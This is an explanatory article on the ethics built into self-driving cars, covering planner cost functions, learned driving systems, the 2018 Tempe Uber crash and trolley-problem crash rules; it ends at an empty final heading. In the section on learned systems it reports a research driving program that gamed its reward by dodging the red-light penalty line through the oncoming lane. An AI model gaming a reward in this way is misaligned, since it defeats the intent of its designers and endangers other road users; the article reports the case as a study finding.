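# The ethics built into self-driving cars: safety, courtesy, data sharing and the environment

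## How a self-driving car decides what to do

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads. This includes the small choices that human drivers make out of habit, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, whether to let another car merge, and how long to sit behind a delivery van. Most of these choices affect somebody outside the car. Squeezing past a cyclist instead of hanging back saves the occupants a few seconds but puts the cyclist at some extra risk. The ethics of self-driving cars concerns how software settles such conflicts of interest, in rare emergencies and on ordinary trips, and who should have a say in how it does so.

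Driverless services are now large enough that how their cars behave matters to people who never ride in one. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) put the number at 15, probably because the two articles count partly opened cities differently. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Data from California's regulator show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without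 a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

Researchers have sorted driving decisions into three levels since the 1980s, and *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to automated vehicles. The operational level is moment-to-moment control of speed, lane position and the gap to the car ahead. The tactical level covers manoeuvres, such as whether and when to overtake or change lanes. The strategic level covers the route and whether to make the trip at all. Waymo's empty miles belong to this level too, since somebody has to decide where a car goes between passengers. Conflicts of interest arise at every level. Half a metre of lane position matters to a cyclist, an overtake matters to oncoming traffic, and a route through a quiet street matters to the people who live there.

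### The planning loop

*Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) describes the decision process as a cycle. Sensors gather information about the surroundings, a program works out possible actions and picks the one with the best expected outcome, and the car carries it out.

Designing a self-driving car requires ethical judgement from the first step, sensing the car's surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three kinds of sensor in the company's cars: lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light; cameras, which detect signs and the colours of traffic lights; and radar, which tracks speeds and works through rain and fog. The cars also use a detailed map. These sources can disagree. Holstein describes a car in heavy weather whose radar indicates a clear street while its camera indicates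 an obstacle ahead. If the software brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, the car will make more needless stops and annoy the drivers behind it. If it waits for two sensors to agree, it will sometimes brake too late. Holstein also considers buying a cheaper, less accurate sensor an ethical choice, because nobody in a driverless car can correct the resulting mistakes.

The rest of the cycle is easiest to follow in a planner simple enough to describe completely. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built one for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded real driving, and an extended version of it won the 2023 nuPlan competition. It works on trajectories. A trajectory is a planned path with a speed at each point, which the software stores as a list of positions at fixed time steps. The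 planner goes through five steps:

1. It forecasts the movements of everyone nearby, on the crude assumption that each road user will keep the same speed and direction for the next eight seconds.
2. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) with three positions: the centre of the lane, one metre to the left and one metre to the right.
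3. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, allowing for the fact that a real car never follows a planned line exactly.
4. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.
5. It picks the candidate with the highest score. If even that one would end in a collision within two seconds, it orders an emergency stop instead.

One pass takes about a tenth of a second. In traffic that reacts to the car, removing the forecasts lowered the planner's driving score from 92 to 86 out of 100, and removing the range of target speeds instead lowered it to 88. Dauner and colleagues introduced that range because any single target speed made the car either aggressive or too slow in some scenes. The planner can choose only from its list of candidates, which never includes a lane change, so no scoring formula could make it pull out fully around a cyclist.

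Within each candidate, an older formula called the Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s₀/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s₀ the safety margin. The parameter a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s₀, that term grows and cancels the acceleration. Dauner and colleagues chose a, s₀ and δ by hand. A larger s₀ gives the driver in front more room but slightly lengthens the trip for everyone behind, so even operational control involves choosing between people's interests.

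### Constraints and costs

Scoring formulas come in two equivalent forms. Some award points, and the software takes the highest total. Others add up costs, and the software takes the lowest. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that one is simply the other multiplied by minus one. In the cost form, the total for a trajectory τ is

J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + w₃c₃(τ) + …

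where each c measures one consideration, such as delay or discomfort, and each w is a weight, the number that fixes how much that consideration counts against the others.

*Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) describes a driving system that took first place in a contest on the simulator CARLA. The system generates 132 candidate trajectories and adds up five penalties for each. One is for departing from a brisk acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Two are for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, along the road and across it. Passengers feel jerk as a lurch. Another is for straying from the reference path. The safety penalty is exp(−γd), where d is the smallest distance between the car and anyone else's predicted position, and γ determines how fast the penalty fades with distance. If γ is 1 per metre, the penalty is 0.37 for passing someone at one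 metre and 0.14 at two metres. Halving γ raises the penalty at two metres to 0.37, so the software has more reason to keep its distance. The builders set γ and the weights on the penalties using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the weights under which example trajectories come out best, rather than by hand. The judgement about how much room to give other people therefore comes from whoever supplied the examples.

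A planner can treat a consideration as a weighted term, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, or as a hard constraint, which excludes any trajectory that violates it. The scoring rules of the nuPlan competition contain something close to both. The simulator takes a weighted average of comfort, progress, time to collision and compliance with the speed limit. It then multiplies that average by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress, most of which reduce the score to zero. Good progress can therefore make up for a little speeding, but nothing can make up for an at-fault collision with another vehicle. A car that avoids all risk by standing still also fails. The designers chose which considerations to average and which to use as multipliers, and a stricter designer could have made the speed limit a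 multiplier.

Sometimes every available trajectory breaks at least one constraint. The software must still choose one, so engineers often write constraints in a soft form. A soft constraint is enforced as long as some candidate trajectory satisfies it. Otherwise, breaking it carries a very large penalty, and the sizes of these penalties rank the constraints by priority.

### A worked example: behind a cyclist

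Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and the software has two candidates left. Overtaking now costs no time and carries 3 units of risk, where risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm from it. Waiting for a wider stretch costs 8 seconds and carries 1 unit. Let time have a weight of 1 per second and risk a weight of w per unit. Then:

- overtaking costs 0 + 3w
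- waiting costs 8 + w

Waiting has the lower total when 8 + w is less than 3w, or when w is greater than 4. If w is 2, the total is 6 for overtaking and 10 for waiting, so the car pulls out. If w is 6, the totals are 18 and 14, so the car stays where it is.

Engineers treat w as one of many tuning parameters and routinely adjust it until the car drives acceptably. It also sets an exchange rate between time and risk. A value of 4 means that the software will delay the car by up to four seconds to remove one unit of risk. In this scene, the cyclist bears most of the risk and the occupants bear the delay, so whoever sets w decides how much of one person's time another person's safety is worth, even if they never think of it that way.

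The decision depends on more than the weight w. If the forecasting step underestimates the danger and puts overtaking at 2 units of risk, the car will wait only when w exceeds 8. If the formula also counts the time of two drivers stuck behind, the total delay is 24 seconds and the threshold rises to 12. If the designers add a hard constraint that no manoeuvre may carry more than 2 units of risk, the car waits whatever the value of w. Formulas for dividing risk among the people involved, and penalties for inconveniencing others, build on this arithmetic.

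Real formulas have many more terms. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, comfort, safety, energy use and collision risk among the usual terms for choosing a path. Knox and colleagues add obedience to the law, wear on the vehicle, pollution, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. They expect the weight given to each group's interests to vary by manufacturer, and even by region for the same car, because driving cultures differ. They looked for research on how to measure whether a formula fits the interests of the people it affects, and found none. They report that designers tend to watch how the resulting system drives and judge by eye.

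### Learned driving systems

In the planners described so far, a reader of the code could find the weights. Many newer systems replace some or all of the hand-written steps with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training. An end-to-end system turns raw sensor data directly into a planned trajectory or steering commands. In 2023, learned planners were not clearly better than hand-written ones. Dauner and colleagues found that the Intelligent Driver Model, then more than twenty years old, drove better in simulation than the best learned planners they tested. But *CaRL* (2025) has since described the first purely learned planner to outscore that group's own rule-based planner both in traffic that reacts to the car and in traffic that does not.

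A learned driving system gets its priorities partly from recorded human driving. Engineers train the network to reproduce that driving, so it also picks up the drivers' habits, including how closely they passed cyclists. Careful drivers rarely get into the situations where mistakes matter most, so the network has few examples of them to imitate. *ExploreVLA* (2026) shows a model trained by imitation hitting a vehicle, passing dangerously close to pedestrians and running a stop sign. After a second stage of training with rewards, the model handled the same scenes correctly.

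Rewards are the second source. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving program entirely this way, with simulated vehicles practising against each other on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The program earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint on the route. The penalty for hitting another vehicle was C(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient between 0 and 1. With C at 1, a collision at 36 kilometres per hour lost 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earned, and ended the drive. Crossing a red light lost at most 1 point, as much as four waypoints earned.

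Each vehicle received its own coefficients, and those with a collision coefficient below 0.1, roughly a tenth of them, were involved in 49 per cent of all collisions. But the cars' behaviour did not follow simply from the list of rewards. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had avoided the penalty by driving around that line through the oncoming lane. Although there was no reward for yielding to pedestrians, the car gave way to 85 per cent of those already on a crosswalk, mostly by passing behind them, and stopped for only 39 per cent of those waiting at the side. These results come from a small research model that its makers consider unfit for real roads, and a commercial developer would test for such failures, but they show that a car's behaviour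 can differ greatly from what a reward was intended to produce. Knox and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their review of 19 published studies, at least 13 of which rewarded rules of thumb such as never changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

The third source is filters, which reject any proposal from the network that breaks a limit and so restore hard constraints at the end of the process. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to score a fixed set of candidates, removes those likely to cause a collision or leave the road, and takes the best of the rest. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that rivals' growing reliance on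 single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, though such a check is meant to catch failures like the Tartu car in the oncoming lane.

Waymo combines all three sources. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once trained its driving system heavily on recordings of human drivers and now trains it mostly on its own driverless trips. It also trains the system in simulation, using rewards and penalties. Another AI system, the Critic, flags driving that falls short, and engineers use improved versions of those scenes as new training data. The Critic checks safety, compliance with traffic law, and how smooth the turns and comfortable the braking are, so its standards shape the next version of the driving system. Neither of Waymo's two accounts includes a figure for how comfort is weighted against caution,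 and a system built this way may not have a single such figure. Finding out how long such a car will delay its passengers for a pedestrian requires watching it drive or staging the scene many times, as Sisask and colleagues did at their crosswalks.

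## The ethics of the car and the ethics of its makers

A car's implemented ethics is the set of priorities among people's interests that its behaviour expresses, whether or not anyone intended them. Makers' ethics is the moral views, intentions and conduct of the people and companies who build and run the car. Suppose a car always waits behind a cyclist until the road widens. Its designers may have cared about cyclists, feared lawsuits or never considered the matter, and the cyclist gets the same room in each case. Finding out how the car treats cyclists therefore means studying its driving, while judging whether its makers acted well means finding out what they knew, wanted and did.

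A company's published principles are weak evidence of the ethics of its cars or of the people who make them. Companies write these principles for customers, investors and regulators, and may do so without changing the cars' software. Even meeting an official standard proves little. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, give the example of the 1970s Ford Pinto, notorious for the position of its rear fuel tank. Its engineers met the rear-impact standards of the time, but people still died in it.

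### Machines that reason about morality

A machine can have ethics built into it without thinking about right and wrong. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of machine. An ethical impact agent is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent automatically reacts ethically to given situations. An explicit ethical agent interprets general principles of conduct to fit different situations. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, as people do. One machine can belong to several of these kinds.

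Every self-driving car is an ethical impact agent, and one with a hard limit on how close it may pass to a pedestrian is also an implicit ethical agent. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that a cost function that gives great weight to pedestrians' safety is not explicit moral reasoning, although it might look like it. A machine that receives a number for each possible outcome and calculates the best total is doing arithmetic, and it remains an implicit agent whatever the numbers represent.

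They also disagree with Moor about how to tell the kinds apart. Moor's test depends on a machine's internal logic, which they consider hopeless for complex and opaque systems. In their test, an outside observer checks whether a theory of ethical conduct predicts the machine's behaviour better than any rival theory, and whether that behaviour is still unpredictable enough that nobody can guarantee compliance. Implemented ethics is also judged from the outside, but it is a weaker requirement, since a car can have priorities in this sense without reasoning about them.

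Engineers have built a few machines that apply moral rules. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a humanoid robot whose builders gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. Every few seconds, an extra layer of software predicted the results of the robot's planned action and attached a large penalty to any result that broke a law, with the largest for harm to humans. Nallur points out that a small slip in the code could have reversed the robot's priorities. The robot would then have behaved appallingly despite its admirable laws, so even a machine with moral rules has to be judged by its behaviour.

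### The argument for implemented ethics

The case for saying that a car's behaviour carries an ethics has four steps:

1. Driving choices distribute benefits and burdens among people.
2. A car in traffic cannot avoid making such choices.
3. A stable pattern in the choices ranks people's interests against one another.
4. A ranking of people's interests is an ethics, so the car's behaviour carries one.

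*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) argues that driving choices rarely set one person against another. It says that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by leaving longer gaps and slowing down when it overtakes a cyclist, with claims competing only in abnormal conditions such as an inevitable collision. That would be right if safety were a threshold that a car either met or missed, but risk comes in degrees, and people have an interest in their time as well as their safety. In the cyclist example of the previous section, nobody was about to crash, and the software still had to weigh seconds of the occupants' time against the cyclist's risk. A car alone on an empty motorway makes few such trade-offs, so the paper's premise holds for a great many driving choices, but not all.

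The claim that choice is unavoidable is harder to dispute. Waiting behind the cyclist is a choice with drawbacks for the people behind, and so is stopping. Even if designers decline to consider a situation, the software will still produce some trajectory when it arises. Handing control to a human is also a choice, because it makes the outcome depend on someone who may not be ready.

Inferring a ranking from a pattern of driving takes more care. In the earlier cyclist example, the car would wait only if w, the weight on risk, was above 4, so an observer who sees it wait can infer that w is above 4. If the same car overtakes when waiting would spare the cyclist the same 2 units of risk but take 14 seconds, 2w must be less than 14, so w is below 7. Observing more scenes would narrow the range. The method works even on a neural network that contains no such number, because the observer only needs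 to find a weight that fits the driving. But if the car sometimes waits and sometimes overtakes in identical scenes, no single weight fits, and there may be no stable ranking to report.

The estimate also depends on who is measuring the risk. A car that passes too close to a cyclist may give the cyclist's safety little weight, or may give it plenty of weight but underestimate the danger. The cyclist faces the same risk either way, so both cars have the same implemented ethics in that scene. To correct the car, an engineer needs to know which explanation is true.

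Evans and colleagues object to calling such a ranking an ethics, because they hold that machines make no ethical decisions. They argue that a computer manipulates numbers and symbols without grasping what they refer to, and that ideas such as dignity are not computable. But their own example shows that people can still judge a machine's behaviour ethically. They imagine a coffee machine that gives out free coffee according to a hidden calculation, and an observer who notices that young men get coffee and old women never do. The machine has no notion of age or gender, but people can recognise the pattern as discriminatory, and Evans and colleagues conclude that designers must constrain how such machines behave. Similarly, a pedestrian signal whose green phase is too short for old people puts drivers' time above theirs, although the signal has no opinions. The "ethics" in "implemented ethics"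 has this modest meaning, which lets people assess the car while leaving blame with people.

### Intention, use and defects

Some philosophers would attribute values to a machine only if its designers intended them. Ibo van de Poel distinguishes between intended values, which designers aim at; realised values, which come about in practice; and embodied values, which designers intend and the product serves when used properly. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, although its designers meant it to, and a bread knife does not embody killing, although people can kill with it.

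On this account, a car that regularly squeezed past cyclists because nobody had thought about them would fail to embody consideration for cyclists, but it would not embody disregard for them. Van de Poel adds that once a harm recurs systematically, designers have a duty to redesign the product. His scheme is suited to assessing what engineers have achieved, but the designers' intentions do not help someone cycling beside the car judge how it treats cyclists.

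Implemented ethics comes closest to van de Poel's realised value, but includes only what a car does reliably in a given kind of situation, a restriction van de Poel himself suggests. A single fatal accident does not prove a self-driving car unsafe, because the circumstances may have been exceptional, and one odd manoeuvre likewise does not show what a car prioritises. Van de Poel also warns that systems which learn can lose values that their designers built in. Companies retrain their driving software repeatedly, so a finding about a car's priorities applies to one version and may not apply to the next.

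Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea that machines contain values. They criticise van de Poel for leaving it unclear whether he locates values in the code or in the wider system of people and machines. They discuss an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering that a social network showed to fewer women than men, although the advertiser had designed it to be neutral. An auction determined who saw which advertisement, and women cost more to reach because other advertisers were bidding heavily for young women. The bias came from the code, the bids and the market together. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that values stay in human beings, who give meaning to what machines do.

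Much of this applies to cars. Leaving a gap for a merging driver can be courteous in one city and obstruct traffic in another, so a description of a car's priorities has to include the roads, laws and habits around it. But the shortage of women in the advertisement's audience was measurable, and the network could have reduced it by changing the auction. Johnson and Verdicchio's view that the bias lies in the system as a whole is a reason to study the car in traffic, and its behavior there can still be judged.

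A bad pattern may also simply be a fault. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues observe that a toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, not attempted murder. They say that when an implicit ethical agent fails, the failure is evidence of a defect, which ordinary product liability rules can deal with. That may be the right category for a court, but a defect can also be an ethical matter. Unlike a fault that strikes at random, one that always falls on wheelchair users leaves them worse protected than everyone else for as long as it lasts. If the makers learn of it and leave it in place, it also reflects their own ethics.

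### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), events ran as follows:

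| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Vehicle, then alternately vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
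| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software failed to predict that she would keep walking. It predicted movement partly by assigning each object a goal based on its classification. A vehicle in a lane, for example, was normally expected to follow the lane, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was assigned no goal. The software could still have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Each time her classification changed, the software also discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new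 object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

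The software's failed predictions probably mattered more than the one second for which it suppressed braking, though that second has become the best-known detail of the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking from that moment within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 miles an hour, because the braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour. The software lost most of the time earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising that she was in the car's path.

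This behaviour was partly a malfunction and partly an expression of priorities. The flickering classification was an error that nobody had chosen. But by design, the system assigned no goal to people crossing away from crosswalks, suppressed braking, and did not brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. The last two features worked as intended. Together, the three features gave people crossing away from crosswalks less protection than people on them, and put avoiding needless emergency stops ahead of reducing harm to someone already in the car's path.

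Avoiding needless stops was a reasonable aim. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With its own emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

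All this made the human operator the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Its self-driving division had a list of core values but no formal safety plan.

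Those last facts concern the makers' ethics, and so does the question of what Uber could have foreseen. Borenstein and colleagues discuss a rule drawn up by a group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists. It holds the people who design, develop or deploy a computing product morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, jointly with anyone who knowingly uses it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train the operators for this, but its software made no allowance for it.

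Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber changed both the car and the organisation, though it could have changed either without the other. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when reclassifying it, and braked hard even when that could only reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also set up a separate safety department and put a second operator back in each car.

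### What makers say about ethics

For *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 Switzerland-based experts who work on automated vehicles about their moral views. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between March 2022 and February 2023. Nine of the experts had programmed decision-making for automated vehicles or developed another part of one. The rest included specialists in automation and traffic control, research directors, company leaders and regulators.

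Twelve of the experts agreed that they, as programmers or designers, would carry some moral responsibility for how the cars behave. Five said they personally carried none, in some cases because they did not work on motion planning. Two thought their own moral outlook would be a suitable guide for programming how cars behave in collisions, eight thought it would not, and four were unsure. One expert claimed to be ambitious, aggressive and risk-taking, and so perhaps not the best model for a cautious car. Another, who programs automated vehicles, would refuse to write instructions for a dilemma without clear guidelines. Seventeen saw a need for an ethical framework, and 14 wanted a broad mix of people to draw it up, which suggests they regard the choice as partly political.

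The sample is small, comes from one country, and was recruited partly through participants' recommendations. The interviews also concentrated on collisions, so they reveal little about these experts' views on following distances or merging. Still, strikingly few of them were willing to have their own morals copied into a car. The programmer who would refuse to handle a dilemma has a defensible position about personal responsibility, but a car that faces the dilemma will still do something.

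Company documents give a more polished picture. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) found 86 usable business or technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that held permits to test automated vehicles in California in June 2020. They read the reports for mentions of 21 ethical issues, adapted from a review of AI ethics guidelines, and checked their reading with a keyword search.

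More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, and none addressed fairness, non-discrimination or justice. The documents also contained no dilemmas about whom to sacrifice in a crash, though these came up in more than half of the 238 academic articles Martinho and colleagues reviewed. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles without passengers, came closest when it remarked that its vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo. The companies wrote these documents for investors, customers and regulators, and the study left out web pages and blog posts, so people in the companies may have considered fairness without mentioning it there. Still, none of the companies explained in these documents how its car balances its passengers' time against a cyclist's risk.

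### When makers and cars part ways

Well-meaning people can produce a car that behaves badly. The Tartu driving program got round red lights by using the oncoming lane, which nobody had wanted it to do. Uber is a less innocent example. Its sensible aim of avoiding false alarms led to a dangerous rule, but the company was also careless about supervision.

A company with poor motives can also build a safe car. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies seem committed to designs that minimise their legal liability, through obedience to traffic rules, quick investigations and software that avoids collisions. They do not accuse the companies of cynicism. But even a manufacturer whose managers saw pedestrians purely as people who might sue would have good reason to build a car that kept well clear of them. Pedestrians would be as safe in front of that car as in front of one built by a company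 whose managers cared about them.

Although the makers' ethics are a poor guide to what a car does today, they help predict how it will treat people in five years' time. If a company makes its cars cautious because it fears lawsuits, that caution will probably extend only as far as its liability. A driver who is delayed for ten seconds will not sue, so such a company has no legal reason to prevent the delay. If the law changed, or a court treated the company leniently after a serious crash, its next software update might make its cars less considerate.

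### Evidence about a car's priorities

Reviewers can find a priority in code and design documents before anyone gets hurt. During any of those 50,000 trips, they could have found the limits on Uber's braking and the lack of a goal for people crossing away from crosswalks. Reading the code works less well for a neural network, and it can mislead where several harmless-looking rules combine. Uber's software had no instruction to ignore a woman with a bicycle, but it had much the same effect because it discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object and assumed that unknown objects were standing still.

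Tests show how the rules work together. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle in front of a standard Volvo of the same model. The car avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Testers can repeat such a scene while changing a single detail, such as whether the dummy is on a crosswalk, to measure how much that detail affects a person's protection. But testers will miss situations they do not think to stage, and a manufacturer can design a car to do well on the test. Borenstein and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests.

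Road data record how real drivers and pedestrians behave in situations that nobody staged. They are best for frequent events, such as how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist, because a few weeks of driving can supply thousands of cases. They give poor early warning of rare events. None of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe involved one of Uber's cars hitting a person while driving itself, so a reviewer who relied on the crash record would have seen no sign of how the software treated someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Outsiders also depend on the company for most of these records, and if it withholds its crash data, they have little beyond their own tests.

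## Unavoidable crashes: protecting occupants or people outside

An unavoidable crash is one in which every path left to the car will hurt somebody, so the software can influence only who is hurt. The academic literature on self-driving cars concentrates on these crashes, as Hölzer notes in *Enter Technico* (2025), a review of a book on such dilemmas. Philosophers usually approach them through the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that Philippa Foot began in 1967.

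### The trolley and the tunnel

In one of Foot's cases, the brakes of a trolley, or tram, fail. The driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. In another case, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth and transplanting the organs. Keeling explains in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) that most people would allow the driver to turn but forbid the surgeon to operate, although each would kill one person and save five. Foot argued that the difference arises because the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. The driver will kill somebody either way, so he may choose the smaller number, but the surgeon may not kill one patient in order to help five others.

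Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch. Foot's reasoning implies that the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought pulling it was permissible. She also thought it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. In a study that Hölzer cites, about 90 per cent of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10 per cent accepted pushing the man. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both judgements but have not agreed on one, and in 2008 Thomson stopped defending the bystander's pulling of the switch.

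In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar described the tunnel problem. A self-driving car with one occupant is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the occupant. Millar asks what the car should do and who should decide. In a reader poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 64 per cent wanted the car to go straight on. Forty-four per cent wanted the passenger to decide, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent the designer or manufacturer. The readers chose to take part, so the poll is a poor measure of public opinion.

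### Rules for the car

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in Science in 2016) uses three situations to distinguish between the main candidate rules. In each, going straight kills whoever is ahead, and swerving kills one person. That person is a passer-by in the first situation and the car's only occupant in the other two.

| Rule | Several pedestrians ahead, passer-by to the side | One pedestrian ahead, obstacle to the side | Several pedestrians ahead, obstacle to the side |
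|---|---|---|---|
| Protect occupants | No answer | Go straight on | Go straight on |
| Minimise deaths | Swerve | Tie | Swerve |
| Never redirect harm onto the uninvolved | Go straight on | Depends on whether the occupant counts as uninvolved | Depends on whether the occupant counts as uninvolved |
| Choose at random | Even chance | Even chance | Even chance |

A manufacturer might owe its passengers special protection, as a doctor owes patients, which would support the first rule. But pedestrians never agreed to that arrangement and gain nothing from the trip. Minimising deaths treats every life as equally important, but it can mean killing a passer-by who was in no danger until the car turned. It also doesn't settle the tunnel problem, because one person dies either way.

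Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a version of the third rule, that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks even people who would divert Foot's trolley are committed to this. Choosing at random gives everyone the same chance of surviving, but with ten people on one side and one on the other, it kills 5.5 people on average, while minimising deaths kills one. Random choice therefore makes more sense as a way to break ties.

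The philosopher Derek Leben proposed another rule, based on John Rawls's idea that a just arrangement does the best it can for whoever is worst off. The car picks the option that minimises the highest risk of death faced by any one person. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) tests this rule on a case where going straight gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 per cent chance. Under Leben's rule the car swerves, because 60 is less than 90, although the expected number of deaths doubles from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues object that someone who did not know which of the four people they would be should prefer the car to go straight, because their chance of dying would then be 22.5 per cent instead of 45 per cent.

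### What people approve of and what they would buy

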